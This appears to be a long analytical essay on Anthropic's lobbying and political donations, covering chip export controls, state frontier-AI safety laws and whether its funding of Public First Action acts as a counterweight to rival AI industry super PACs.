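Export controls would directly hurt some of Anthropic's rivals, as critics say. That is the stated aim of the controls, since Anthropic wants American developers to stay ahead of Chinese ones. Chip companies would bear most of the cost. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes three bills that congressional leaders plan to attach to the annual defence bill.

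The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop Nvidia and other companies from selling chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months. It also targets Chinese developers that rent advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chip-making machines from the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. ASML expects about a fifth of this year's revenue to come from China. Nvidia made $2.4 billion in China last quarter from less advanced chips, though it has told investors not to expect future revenue from there.

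Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other American developers would all gain if export controls left their Chinese competitors with fewer chips. They might also find chips easier to buy, since Nvidia could sell them more of its output. Anthropic's support for the controls is therefore good evidence that it backs rules that help American AI companies as a group, but it is almost no evidence of an attempt to get ahead of OpenAI.

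The controls may also offset a disadvantage that the safety rules would create. An American agency can't do much to a Chinese developer with no staff or sales in the United States, and Americans could still download its published models. The safety rules alone would raise costs for American companies and leave many Chinese ones unaffected. By supporting both policies, Anthropic is giving up less than a company that supported only the safety rules would.

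Under the Framework, developers would only monitor for "unauthorized" distillation and have channels for reporting it to the government and to one another. In its July announcement, Anthropic goes further and supports policies to "curb" distillation attacks, without saying how. These measures would help the companies with the best models, because distillation is a cheap way to catch up with them. They would hurt Chinese laboratories and any American start-up that trains on a rival's outputs without permission.

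A developer's own terms of service determine which uses of its model's answers are "unauthorized." Strong legal action against distillation could therefore give Anthropic the government's help in enforcing a ban on using Claude to build competing products. Channels for sharing information among the leading developers could also make it easier for them to shut out the same customer together. Lawmakers could protect national security without giving incumbents that much control by limiting the rules to stolen accounts, disguised identities and foreign adversaries.

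### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic answered the accusation in its February announcement. It said that good regulation means "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". It also said that it wasn't trying to hold back smaller developers, since transparency rules should apply only to developers with the most powerful models.

The claim about small developers is mostly right. The Framework would exempt nearly every AI start-up, and the exemption has become more generous since 2025. But a mid-sized developer, the kind of company most likely to challenge the leaders in a few years, would lose the exemption once it crossed the threshold. Anthropic's announcement doesn't address that case.

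The part about scrutiny is true, but a rule can impose costs on Anthropic and still help it if its competitors' costs are proportionally higher. The advantage over OpenAI and Google looks small, though, because all three companies already have large safety and legal teams, and ARI notes that each has published a blueprint for federal legislation. The evidence fits a suspicion about the leading companies as a group better than it fits David Sacks's accusation against Anthropic alone.

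ARI, an advocacy group that Public First's Brad Carson helped found, makes the opposite objection. It argues that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's safety practices to be adequate, and that companies that might benefit from weak oversight shouldn't write the rules that bind them. This is a little unfair to the Framework, which would let an agency act when an evaluation found that a model posed a significant risk of catastrophe. But an independent evaluator would make that finding, and the Framework doesn't specify much of the standard the evaluator would apply.

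On at least one point, Anthropic is asking for less than New York and Illinois already require. The Framework would give developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, as California does, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says Congress should override state law only if the federal law is at least as strong as the Framework. Congress could meet that condition and still replace a 72-hour deadline with a 15-day one. Anthropic could fix this by asking for a federal law at least as strong as the strictest state law on each point.

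### Which of the rules are law

Only California's law on frontier models was in force in early December 2026. New York and Illinois have passed theirs, but the main duties in those laws start later.

| Rule | Legal status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Safety frameworks and incident reports | In force in California since January 2026; New York's law starts in January 2027; Illinois requires frameworks from January 2028 |
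| Independent audits | Illinois only, every year from January 2028 |
| Security | State laws make large developers explain how they protect unreleased weights |
| Civil penalties | Up to $1 million in California; up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois |
| Power to block a model | No general statute; senators are discussing one |
| Further export controls | Three bills due to join the annual defence bill |
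| Measures against distillation | Not among the duties in the three state laws |

These laws are similar enough that a developer following all three doesn't face triple the burden. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the laws have in effect created a national standard, because developers of advanced models operate across the country. Latham & Watkins expects existing compliance programmes to need only modest changes for Illinois, apart from the audit. This weakens the argument that state laws on frontier models have become an unmanageable patchwork.

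Congress has several proposals but has not passed a law. The FRONTIER Act would require audits and transparency reports, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Senators were drafting a plan that would go further, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. The negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had published no text by mid-September.

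### How far Anthropic's influence can be traced

Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action can't explain why the California and New York laws passed, because the governors signed them in September and December 2025, before the first gift. Anthropic did have other ways to influence the laws. It endorsed California's SB 53, and CSIS describes Anthropic's 2025 proposal as explicitly intended to inform the state debates.

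The laws resemble that proposal in requiring developers to write and publish safety frameworks, but their differences from it suggest legislators weren't simply copying Anthropic. The revenue threshold is five times the example Anthropic gave, and the laws cover the protection of model weights, which CSIS was surprised to find missing from Anthropic's proposal. A California Legislature analysis lists three advocacy groups as sponsors of SB 53 (Economic Security California Action, Encode and Secure AI Project) and doesn't list Anthropic.

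Companies seem to have weakened these laws. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required audits from 2030, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis, but the final law left audits optional. New York dropped a similar requirement, along with a duty not to release models that posed too great a risk. CSIS attributes such changes to industry opposition but does not say which companies were responsible. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gave lawmakers their views, so it is hard to tell what effect each had.

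Illinois is a better candidate for Anthropic's influence. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), about five months after the first gift. The bill kept its audit requirement even though TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, complained in committee that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, the Springfield Business Journal reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. If industry opposition kept audits out of the other two states' laws, support from two leading developers may have helped keep them in this one.

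That would be influence in favour of a rule that costs Anthropic money, and OpenAI shares any credit or blame for it. Anthropic's support probably wasn't decisive for the bill as a whole, since the Daily Herald reports that the House passed it unanimously and only five senators voted against it.

The timing of the senators' draft suggests that Anthropic may have influenced it, but doesn't establish that it did. In June, the company said its proposed blocking power went beyond anything in Congress, and by September senators were drafting such a power. But in the same months the government had restricted Anthropic's models, and officials had become more worried about AI's threat to computer security. The senators might have reached the same idea without reading the Framework. Their draft also includes a general duty of care that Anthropic hadn't proposed.

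OpenAI published its own federal proposal eight days before Anthropic's, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). The paper found that OpenAI had worked out preemption in far more detail than how to measure risk or who would assess it. A Senate bill with a sweeping override of state laws and vague safety duties would look more like OpenAI's plan than Anthropic's.

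Shared wording would be stronger evidence, and one example has turned up outside Congress. Anthropic's Framework warns against letting a federal law "occupy the field of AI regulation" beyond the functions Congress has expressly taken over. ARI's later paper contains the same phrase in a longer passage that nearly matches the Framework's. ARI may have borrowed it from Anthropic, or both may have taken it from an earlier text. Either way, the passage limits preemption, so it would preserve state laws that bind Anthropic.

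The export controls are closest to becoming federal law. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed them on December 3. Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed to add them to the defence bill. Anthropic had lobbied on the AI OVERWATCH Act, but the Republican Jim Banks championed it and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren backed all three bills, so Anthropic was at most one supporter among many. A year earlier, Nvidia had successfully lobbied, with White House backing, to remove a similar measure from the defence bill. Banks told Nvidia's chief executive at a hearing that the company had spent $5 million fighting it.

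## Whether Anthropic's money is a counterweight

A company can profit from a rule and still serve the public by campaigning for it. Anthropic's defenders make roughly this argument about its political spending, saying that somebody has to offset the money on the other side, whatever the company gains. Public First has positioned itself as a counterweight to Leading the Future, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group*.

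A counterweight is political money or effort that offsets an opposing interest enough to change what lawmakers hear or do. Anthropic's money fits that description if it meets four conditions:

1. Its aims conflict with those of the money on the other side.
2. There is enough of it to matter.
3. It is independent of the interest it checks.
4. It has some effect on what lawmakers hear or do.

The idea comes from economics. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *American Capitalism* (1952) that big companies were now restrained mainly by powerful workers, customers and suppliers, rather than by competition between sellers. He called this countervailing power. A large steel company faced a large steelworkers' union. The department store chain Sears bought so many tyres that it could get them far below the market price. Both the union and Sears were acting in their own interest, though Sears passed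 part of the saving on to shoppers.

Galbraith saw that this could fail. When demand was high, a company could grant its union's wage claim and add the cost to its prices, so the two strong parties settled at everyone else's expense. George Stigler objected in 1954 that Galbraith hadn't explained why two powerful groups would eliminate monopoly profits rather than divide them.

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), a later study by Frank Baumgartner, Jeffrey Berry and colleagues, followed 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington. It found that the richer side had only a small advantage, partly because most coalitions mixed rich and poor groups. Policy didn't change on most issues during the study, so the side defending existing policy usually won. Money could still matter a great deal earlier, since Congress may never take up an issue that nobody can afford to raise.

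### Where the aims conflict

Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* calls Anthropic "an outlier in the industry" because its peers have mostly backed groups that want to prevent a patchwork of state rules. The two networks do conflict, but over less than their advertising budgets suggest.

In New York, for example, Governor Kathy Hochul persuaded lawmakers to weaken the RAISE Act's reporting requirements and penalties before she signed it. Leading the Future supported the weaker law but still spent about $8 million opposing Alex Bores, in large part because he had pushed for the stronger version, CNBC reported. Public First spent more to support him. The two networks were therefore fighting over how strict such a law should be.

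Anthropic and Leading the Future agree that children need protection online, and neither rules out a federal law that overrides the states. They disagree about how strong that law would have to be, as do politicians. Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws is "going to be the foundation of anything we do". Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, said that members of both parties disapprove of "preempting with nothing". Anthropic's aims conflict with Leading the Future's as long as Congress might pass a weak law that overrides the states, but much of the conflict would disappear if Congress settled on a strong one.

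### How the two sides compare in money

Most figures in the table comparing the networks come from the filings and trackers described in earlier sections. The figures for Public First's super PACs come partly from Koltai (2026), *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. Koltai found that Public First Action had given $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC, $7.9 million to Defending Our Values PAC and $1 million to Public First PAC. Named donors gave the three committees about $5 million more.

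| Measure | Leading the Future's side | Public First's side | Leading the Future's side per $1 on the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total announced | more than $140 million | at least $100 million, with Anthropic's second gift | $1.40 |
| Outside money in the super PACs | about $76 million | about $30 million | $2.50 |
| Independent expenditures | $37.6 million | $23.3 million by late October | $1.60 |
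| The Bores race | $8.2 million | $13.2 million | $0.60 |
| All other races | $29.4 million | $10.1 million | $2.90 |
| Federal lobbying, January–June 2026 | $2.22 million (OpenAI) | $3.53 million (Anthropic) | $0.60 |

Leading the Future is ahead on most measures, but the size of its lead varies a lot. Public First outspent it by more than 50% in the Bores race, but everywhere else Leading the Future spent nearly three times as much as Public First. A candidate in Texas or Illinois who wanted protection from Leading the Future's money therefore had much less reason than Bores to count on Public First.

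The lobbying row is only a rough comparison, because OpenAI isn't a donor to Leading the Future and the row leaves out Andreessen Horowitz's own lobbying. Adding Meta would reverse the result, since Meta spent about $13 million on federal lobbying in the same six months, although that lobbying covered many subjects besides AI.

Koltai puts Leading the Future's receipts much higher, at $125 million, but this probably counts the $50 million from Andreessen and Horowitz twice, as Campaign Legal Center's complaint did. The committee's cash supports the lower figure. It had paid out about $52 million, so receipts of $125 million would have left it about $73 million, but the whole network reported having only $34 million shortly before the election.

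Public First looks smaller when more of the industry's money is counted. Meta is putting $65 million into super PACs that work on state elections and oppose lawmakers who support AI regulation, according to Public Citizen. Innovation Council Action, which is close to the White House, said it planned to spend $100 million, Transformer reported. If all that money materialised, the announced total on that side would be about $305 million, three times Public First's. Leading the Future has also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, WYSU (2026) reported.

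Brad Carson, who leads Public First Action, has always conceded that Leading the Future has far more money. He told Transformer that his side needs less because the public agrees with it. That claim is self-serving, but it fits Baumgartner and colleagues' finding that the richer side often fails to win. Public First also has the easier job on preemption. State AI laws are already in place, so it only has to stop Congress from overriding them, while Leading the Future has to get a bill through both chambers. On a new federal safety law, the positions are reversed, and Public First would need far more help.

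Most of the election money in the table came from donors other than Anthropic. Anthropic's $40 million may not pay for election work, so it is fairer to compare it with the budget of Build American AI, the nonprofit in Leading the Future's network that runs advertising on AI policy. Nobody outside the network knows that budget, but Build American AI and the state committees have probably shared at most the roughly $39 million that is unexplained in the super PACs' filings. Anthropic's gifts alone could match that. The company may therefore have been a full counterweight to Leading the Future in public education and issue advertising, though not to the whole industry.

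### Whether an AI company can check the AI industry

Independence is the hardest condition for Anthropic to meet. Galbraith expected a powerful seller's workers or customers to check it, but Anthropic sells the same kind of product as OpenAI and Google. It can therefore oppose them when they want lighter rules and it doesn't, but it has no reason to oppose anything that all AI developers want.

Data centres, the AI issue that did most to move voters in 2026, are the clearest case where Anthropic's money doesn't offset its rivals' spending. Gallup found that 70% of Americans oppose the construction of AI data centres in their area, according to Campaign Legal Center. Leading the Future's network has a committee that supports candidates who favour data centres. Anthropic needs data centres too and has lobbied for faster permits, and neither of its announcements about Public First Action mentions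 local opposition to them.

Critics of money in politics treat the two camps as one interest. Campaign Legal Center calls them "Big AI" and counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI developers, executives and investors. It argues that when an industry's main players dominate the debate about their own regulation, they drown out ordinary people's concerns. Public Citizen makes the same argument about corporate super PACs in general, and cites Anthropic's first $20 million as an example of corporate money that doesn't appear in federal election filings. That complaint is fair even if one likes what the money paid for.

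This objection has some force in Congress. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have published detailed plans for federal law, and Anthropic has given congressional offices a draft bill. A member with two aides and no expertise in AI could easily conclude that the choice is between the two companies' plans. A senator who wanted to protect people's jobs or keep their electricity bills down would find little help in either. If the two sides made a deal, it might resemble the settlement between company and union that worried Galbraith. The result might be a single federal law that suited every large developer and protected the public less than state laws had.

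The 2026 elections are evidence against the stronger claim that nobody else can be heard. Opponents of data centres won nearly all the local ballot measures without money from either network. Demand Progress, an advocacy group outside both camps, set up a website to track Leading the Future's campaign spending. *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms* (Stan, 2026) cites Citation Needed's tracker, which puts AI super PAC spending on congressional races at $79 million. The two networks account for only about $61 million of that. Late spending by the networks may explain part of the remaining $18 million, but other groups clearly had some money too.

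One of those groups, Guardrails Alliance, announced $1.2 million in advertising against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed, two Republicans and one Democrat (Curi, 2026, *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*). Public First had mostly avoided attacks. By July it had spent $98,000 opposing candidates and more than $20 million supporting them, according to Citation Needed.

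OpenAI's own employees come closest to what Galbraith had in mind. Leading the Future lost the second $25 million it had expected from Greg Brockman and his wife because of the pressure on him that Lovely described. That sum is more than Public First's super PACs had spent on all their campaigns by late October.

### Whether Public First is independent of Anthropic

The Public First network could hardly check Anthropic if Anthropic controlled it. Citation Needed describes the network as "funded chiefly by" the company, which is hard to reconcile with the group's own totals, in which Anthropic's share is at most 40%. The description is wrong about the super PACs regardless, because the company's money can't go to them.

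There is only slight evidence that Public First sets its positions independently of Anthropic. According to PYMNTS, it campaigns for whistleblower protections, which Anthropic didn't mention when it announced either gift. But Anthropic doesn't oppose these protections, so supporting them doesn't put Public First in conflict with its donor. ARI, the advocacy group that Carson helped to found, has objected to companies writing the rules that bind them, but objecting to company influence in general is easier than publicly opposing a donor.

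A better test would be an issue on which Anthropic wants weaker rules than the safeguards side could get. A good candidate is the deadline for reporting serious incidents, which is 15 days in Anthropic's proposal and 72 hours in New York and Illinois. If Public First Action spent money to put the 72-hour deadline into federal law, that would be good evidence of its independence from Anthropic. If it praised a bill with the 15-day limit and never mentioned the difference, people would have reason to think that Anthropic, its largest known donor, had some influence on its priorities.

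### Broad support and few paid advocates

The best reply to the objection about two industry factions is that the public already agrees with one of them. In the poll Anthropic cited with its first donation, 69% of Americans wanted the government to do more to regulate AI, and most voters in NBC News's March poll thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits. A donor who pays to spread a view most people already hold isn't obviously drowning out the public.

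The support is shallow, though. AI ranked well down the list of issues in Blue Rose Research's survey. People who want "more regulation" may also have different things in mind, such as protecting children from chatbots, saving jobs or keeping a data centre out of their town, and hardly anyone has a view on how many calculations should make a model subject to an audit. The 69% figure is therefore good evidence that the public wants some rules, but weak evidence that it wants the particular rules Anthropic promotes.

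Broad support also doesn't pay for lobbyists. The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) that when a benefit is spread thinly over many people, each has little reason to work for it.

To use invented numbers, suppose a safety rule would save each of 250 million American adults $4 a year in expected harm, or $1 billion in total, and would cost five AI developers $100 million a year each. The rule's benefits would be twice its costs. But few people would spend an afternoon calling Congress over $4, while each developer could spend $10 million to stop the rule and still come out far ahead if it succeeded. Lawmakers would then hear from a $50 million opposition campaign and almost nobody else. If one of the five developers funded the rule's supporters instead, it would correct part of that imbalance, whatever its reasons.

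Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action thinks this describes Washington well. He told POGO that AI companies spend historic amounts on lobbying and politics because "the American people are demanding accountability, transparency, and regulation". He complains that all of the money opposes regulation, which can't be literally true given what Public First has raised. But his organisation, like Public First, campaigns for safeguards, and he evidently doesn't think his side is the richer one.

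Anthropic made a similar point when it announced its first gift, saying there were "few organized efforts" to help people and politicians who understood what was at stake. This argument was stronger in February than in July. By the end of June, other donors had given Public First Action about $60 million, so the cause no longer lacked rich supporters. Anthropic still doubled its gift three weeks later.

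Public Citizen would rather remove the big money than balance it. It supports the Abolish Super PACs Act, the DISCLOSE Act and a constitutional amendment to let Congress limit corporate election spending. Until such measures pass, a safeguards group that refused large gifts would be outspent. But if Carson is right that public opinion is his side's main strength, a law abolishing super PACs would hurt Public First less than Leading the Future, and Public First should be glad to support one.

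### What lawmakers heard

Lawmakers are hearing more about AI safeguards than they used to. POGO reported that members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 AI bills, about half of which the American Action Forum, a policy group, classifies as aimed at reducing harm. Carson told CNBC that he had seen more bills and more discussion, but he connected the increase with worries about powerful new models such as Mythos and Claude Fable. Those models would have alarmed Congress even without Public First.

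Public First also can't take credit for the most important defeat of preemption, because the Senate rejected the ten-year ban on state AI laws four months before the group existed. Representative Lori Trahan came out in favour of letting stricter state laws survive just after her party won the House, and that win is a simpler explanation for her position than any advertising campaign.

The campaign advertising can't have taught lawmakers much about AI policy, since so little of it was about AI. Koltai confirmed this pattern in an analysis of more than 300 online video campaigns. In Texas, the two halves of Public First's network ran advertisements for a Republican, Carlos De La Cruz, and a Democrat, Colin Allred, that took opposite positions on Trump. A winning candidate may learn from the filings who helped, but those advertisements won't have led voters to ask for AI safeguards.

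Public First's nonprofit work, such as the advertisement asking voters to call Josh Gottheimer, is more likely to have given lawmakers an actual message. In July, Public First began a $15 million project to increase support for safeguards among Republicans and other conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). This seems a sensible use of the money, because many Republican leaders want to override the states and Carson's side already has plenty of Democratic support. Nobody has yet published evidence that the project changed a vote.

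Public First could test whether such campaigns work by running its advertising in a random 20 of 40 similar congressional districts, then comparing how many calls the members received and which bills they co-sponsored. With only 40 members, the test would miss a small effect on co-sponsorship but should detect a large change in the number of calls.

Anthropic's money may also have reassured politicians who wrongly believed it was paying for election campaigns. That reassurance should have weakened once Transformer revealed the restriction in April, unless people didn't notice or the group's other donors had made up for it.

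Lawmakers may need less reassurance now. White argues that much of the tech super PACs' power in Congress comes from lawmakers' fear of them, and that the midterms have greatly reduced that fear. In the most striking case, the cryptocurrency industry spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown, whose 2024 defeat had made Fairshake famous, out of the Senate, but he won an Ohio seat in 2026. Lawmakers could see from that race, in which Anthropic's money played no part, that a candidate can survive an enormous hostile campaign.

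### Taking away each side's money

Public First Action may have had enough money to fund its super PACs without Anthropic's $40 million. If its other donors paid what the group announced, their $60 million would have covered the $24.3 million it passed to those PACs and left almost $36 million for everything else.

Without Anthropic's gifts, Public First Action would have had less money for its education work. The group had about $76 million for purposes other than elections, and the project aimed at conservatives took up a fifth of that. Without the gifts, the same project would have used more than 40% of a smaller budget. The group would probably have run fewer issue campaigns in fewer states, but it would still have been one of the largest groups working on AI policy.

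This assumes that the other donors would have given just as much without Anthropic, which may overstate what they would have given. Transformer suggested that the first gift drew attention to the group and may have attracted more money. The next table shows what would have happened if some of the other donors had not given. It also applies the usual tax limit on election spending, which is just under half of the total.

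| Other donors, without Anthropic's gifts | Public First Action's money | Limit on election spending | Could it have passed on $24.3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All still give | $60 million | $30 million | Yes |
| A quarter of the money disappears | $45 million | $22.5 million | Not quite |
| Half of the money disappears | $30 million | $15 million | No |

Anthropic's gifts therefore mattered to the election campaign only if they attracted a lot of other money. That seems possible for the early months, when the group was new and needed to look serious, but less likely by June. Carson and Chris Stewart had planned to raise $50 million before Anthropic gave anything. The organisers told Axios that the $20 million they raised in the last ten days of June reflected a growing backlash against Leading the Future's spending. Bores lost his primary in the middle of those ten days.

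If Leading the Future had never existed, Public First might not have existed either, since Carson and Stewart founded it in response. Even if it had, it would certainly have found it harder to raise money without an opponent. Anthropic would have needed another group to give to.

Anthropic would probably have paid for influence even without Leading the Future. It nearly tripled its lobbying between the first and second quarters of 2025 and published its transparency proposal that July, before Leading the Future launched in August. Its stated reasons for giving to Public First Action have also changed. In February 2026 it pointed to the money on the other side, but in July it explained its second gift by the rapid progress of AI models and the need to prepare governments for them, without mentioning opposing money.

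The July announcement suggests that Anthropic would have given at least some of the money even without a rival super PAC to counter, though the company may just have wanted to keep its name out of the super PAC fight after months of bad press about it. Without Leading the Future, Anthropic could still have pointed to opposition from Meta, Andreessen Horowitz's lobbyists and a White House hostile to state AI laws. A reasonable guess is that it would have given roughly the first $20 million to some group anyway, and that Leading the Future made the decision quicker and easier to defend.

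If that is right, "counterweight" poorly describes why Anthropic gave. It can still describe what the money did, because a donation can offset rival spending whatever the donor's motive.

### A gift that is both

Galbraith's examples show that a counterweight can also be a selfish investment, though people who argue about Anthropic's money often assume it must be one or the other. Sears wanted cheap tyres in order to make money, and its shoppers benefited because their interests happened to match its own. They would have stopped benefiting if Sears had found it more profitable to keep the whole saving.

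The same can happen within a single bill. Suppose, with invented figures, that a bill on frontier AI has two parts. Independent audits would be worth $500 million a year to the public after all their costs. Strict rules against distillation would make Anthropic's models harder to copy, which would bring the company $80 million a year but cost everyone else $100 million in higher prices and lost competition. Other developers are paying to defeat the bill. Anthropic gives $20 million to a group that supports it, which raises the bill's chance of passing by five percentage points.

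On average, the gift is worth $20 million a year to the public (5% of $400 million) and $4 million a year to Anthropic (5% of $80 million). Anthropic would recover its money in five years if the law lasted that long. The gift offsets the other developers' money, helps the public and makes a profit, and these figures don't depend on the company's motives.

Then a senator proposes an amendment to remove the distillation rules. The amended bill would be worth $500 million a year to the public instead of $400 million, and Anthropic would earn nothing from those rules. If the group that Anthropic funds supports the amendment, it is still a counterweight, and more independent than its critics thought. If it spends Anthropic's money to defeat the amendment, the gift that helped the public against one set of companies is now costing the public $100 million a year to benefit another set.
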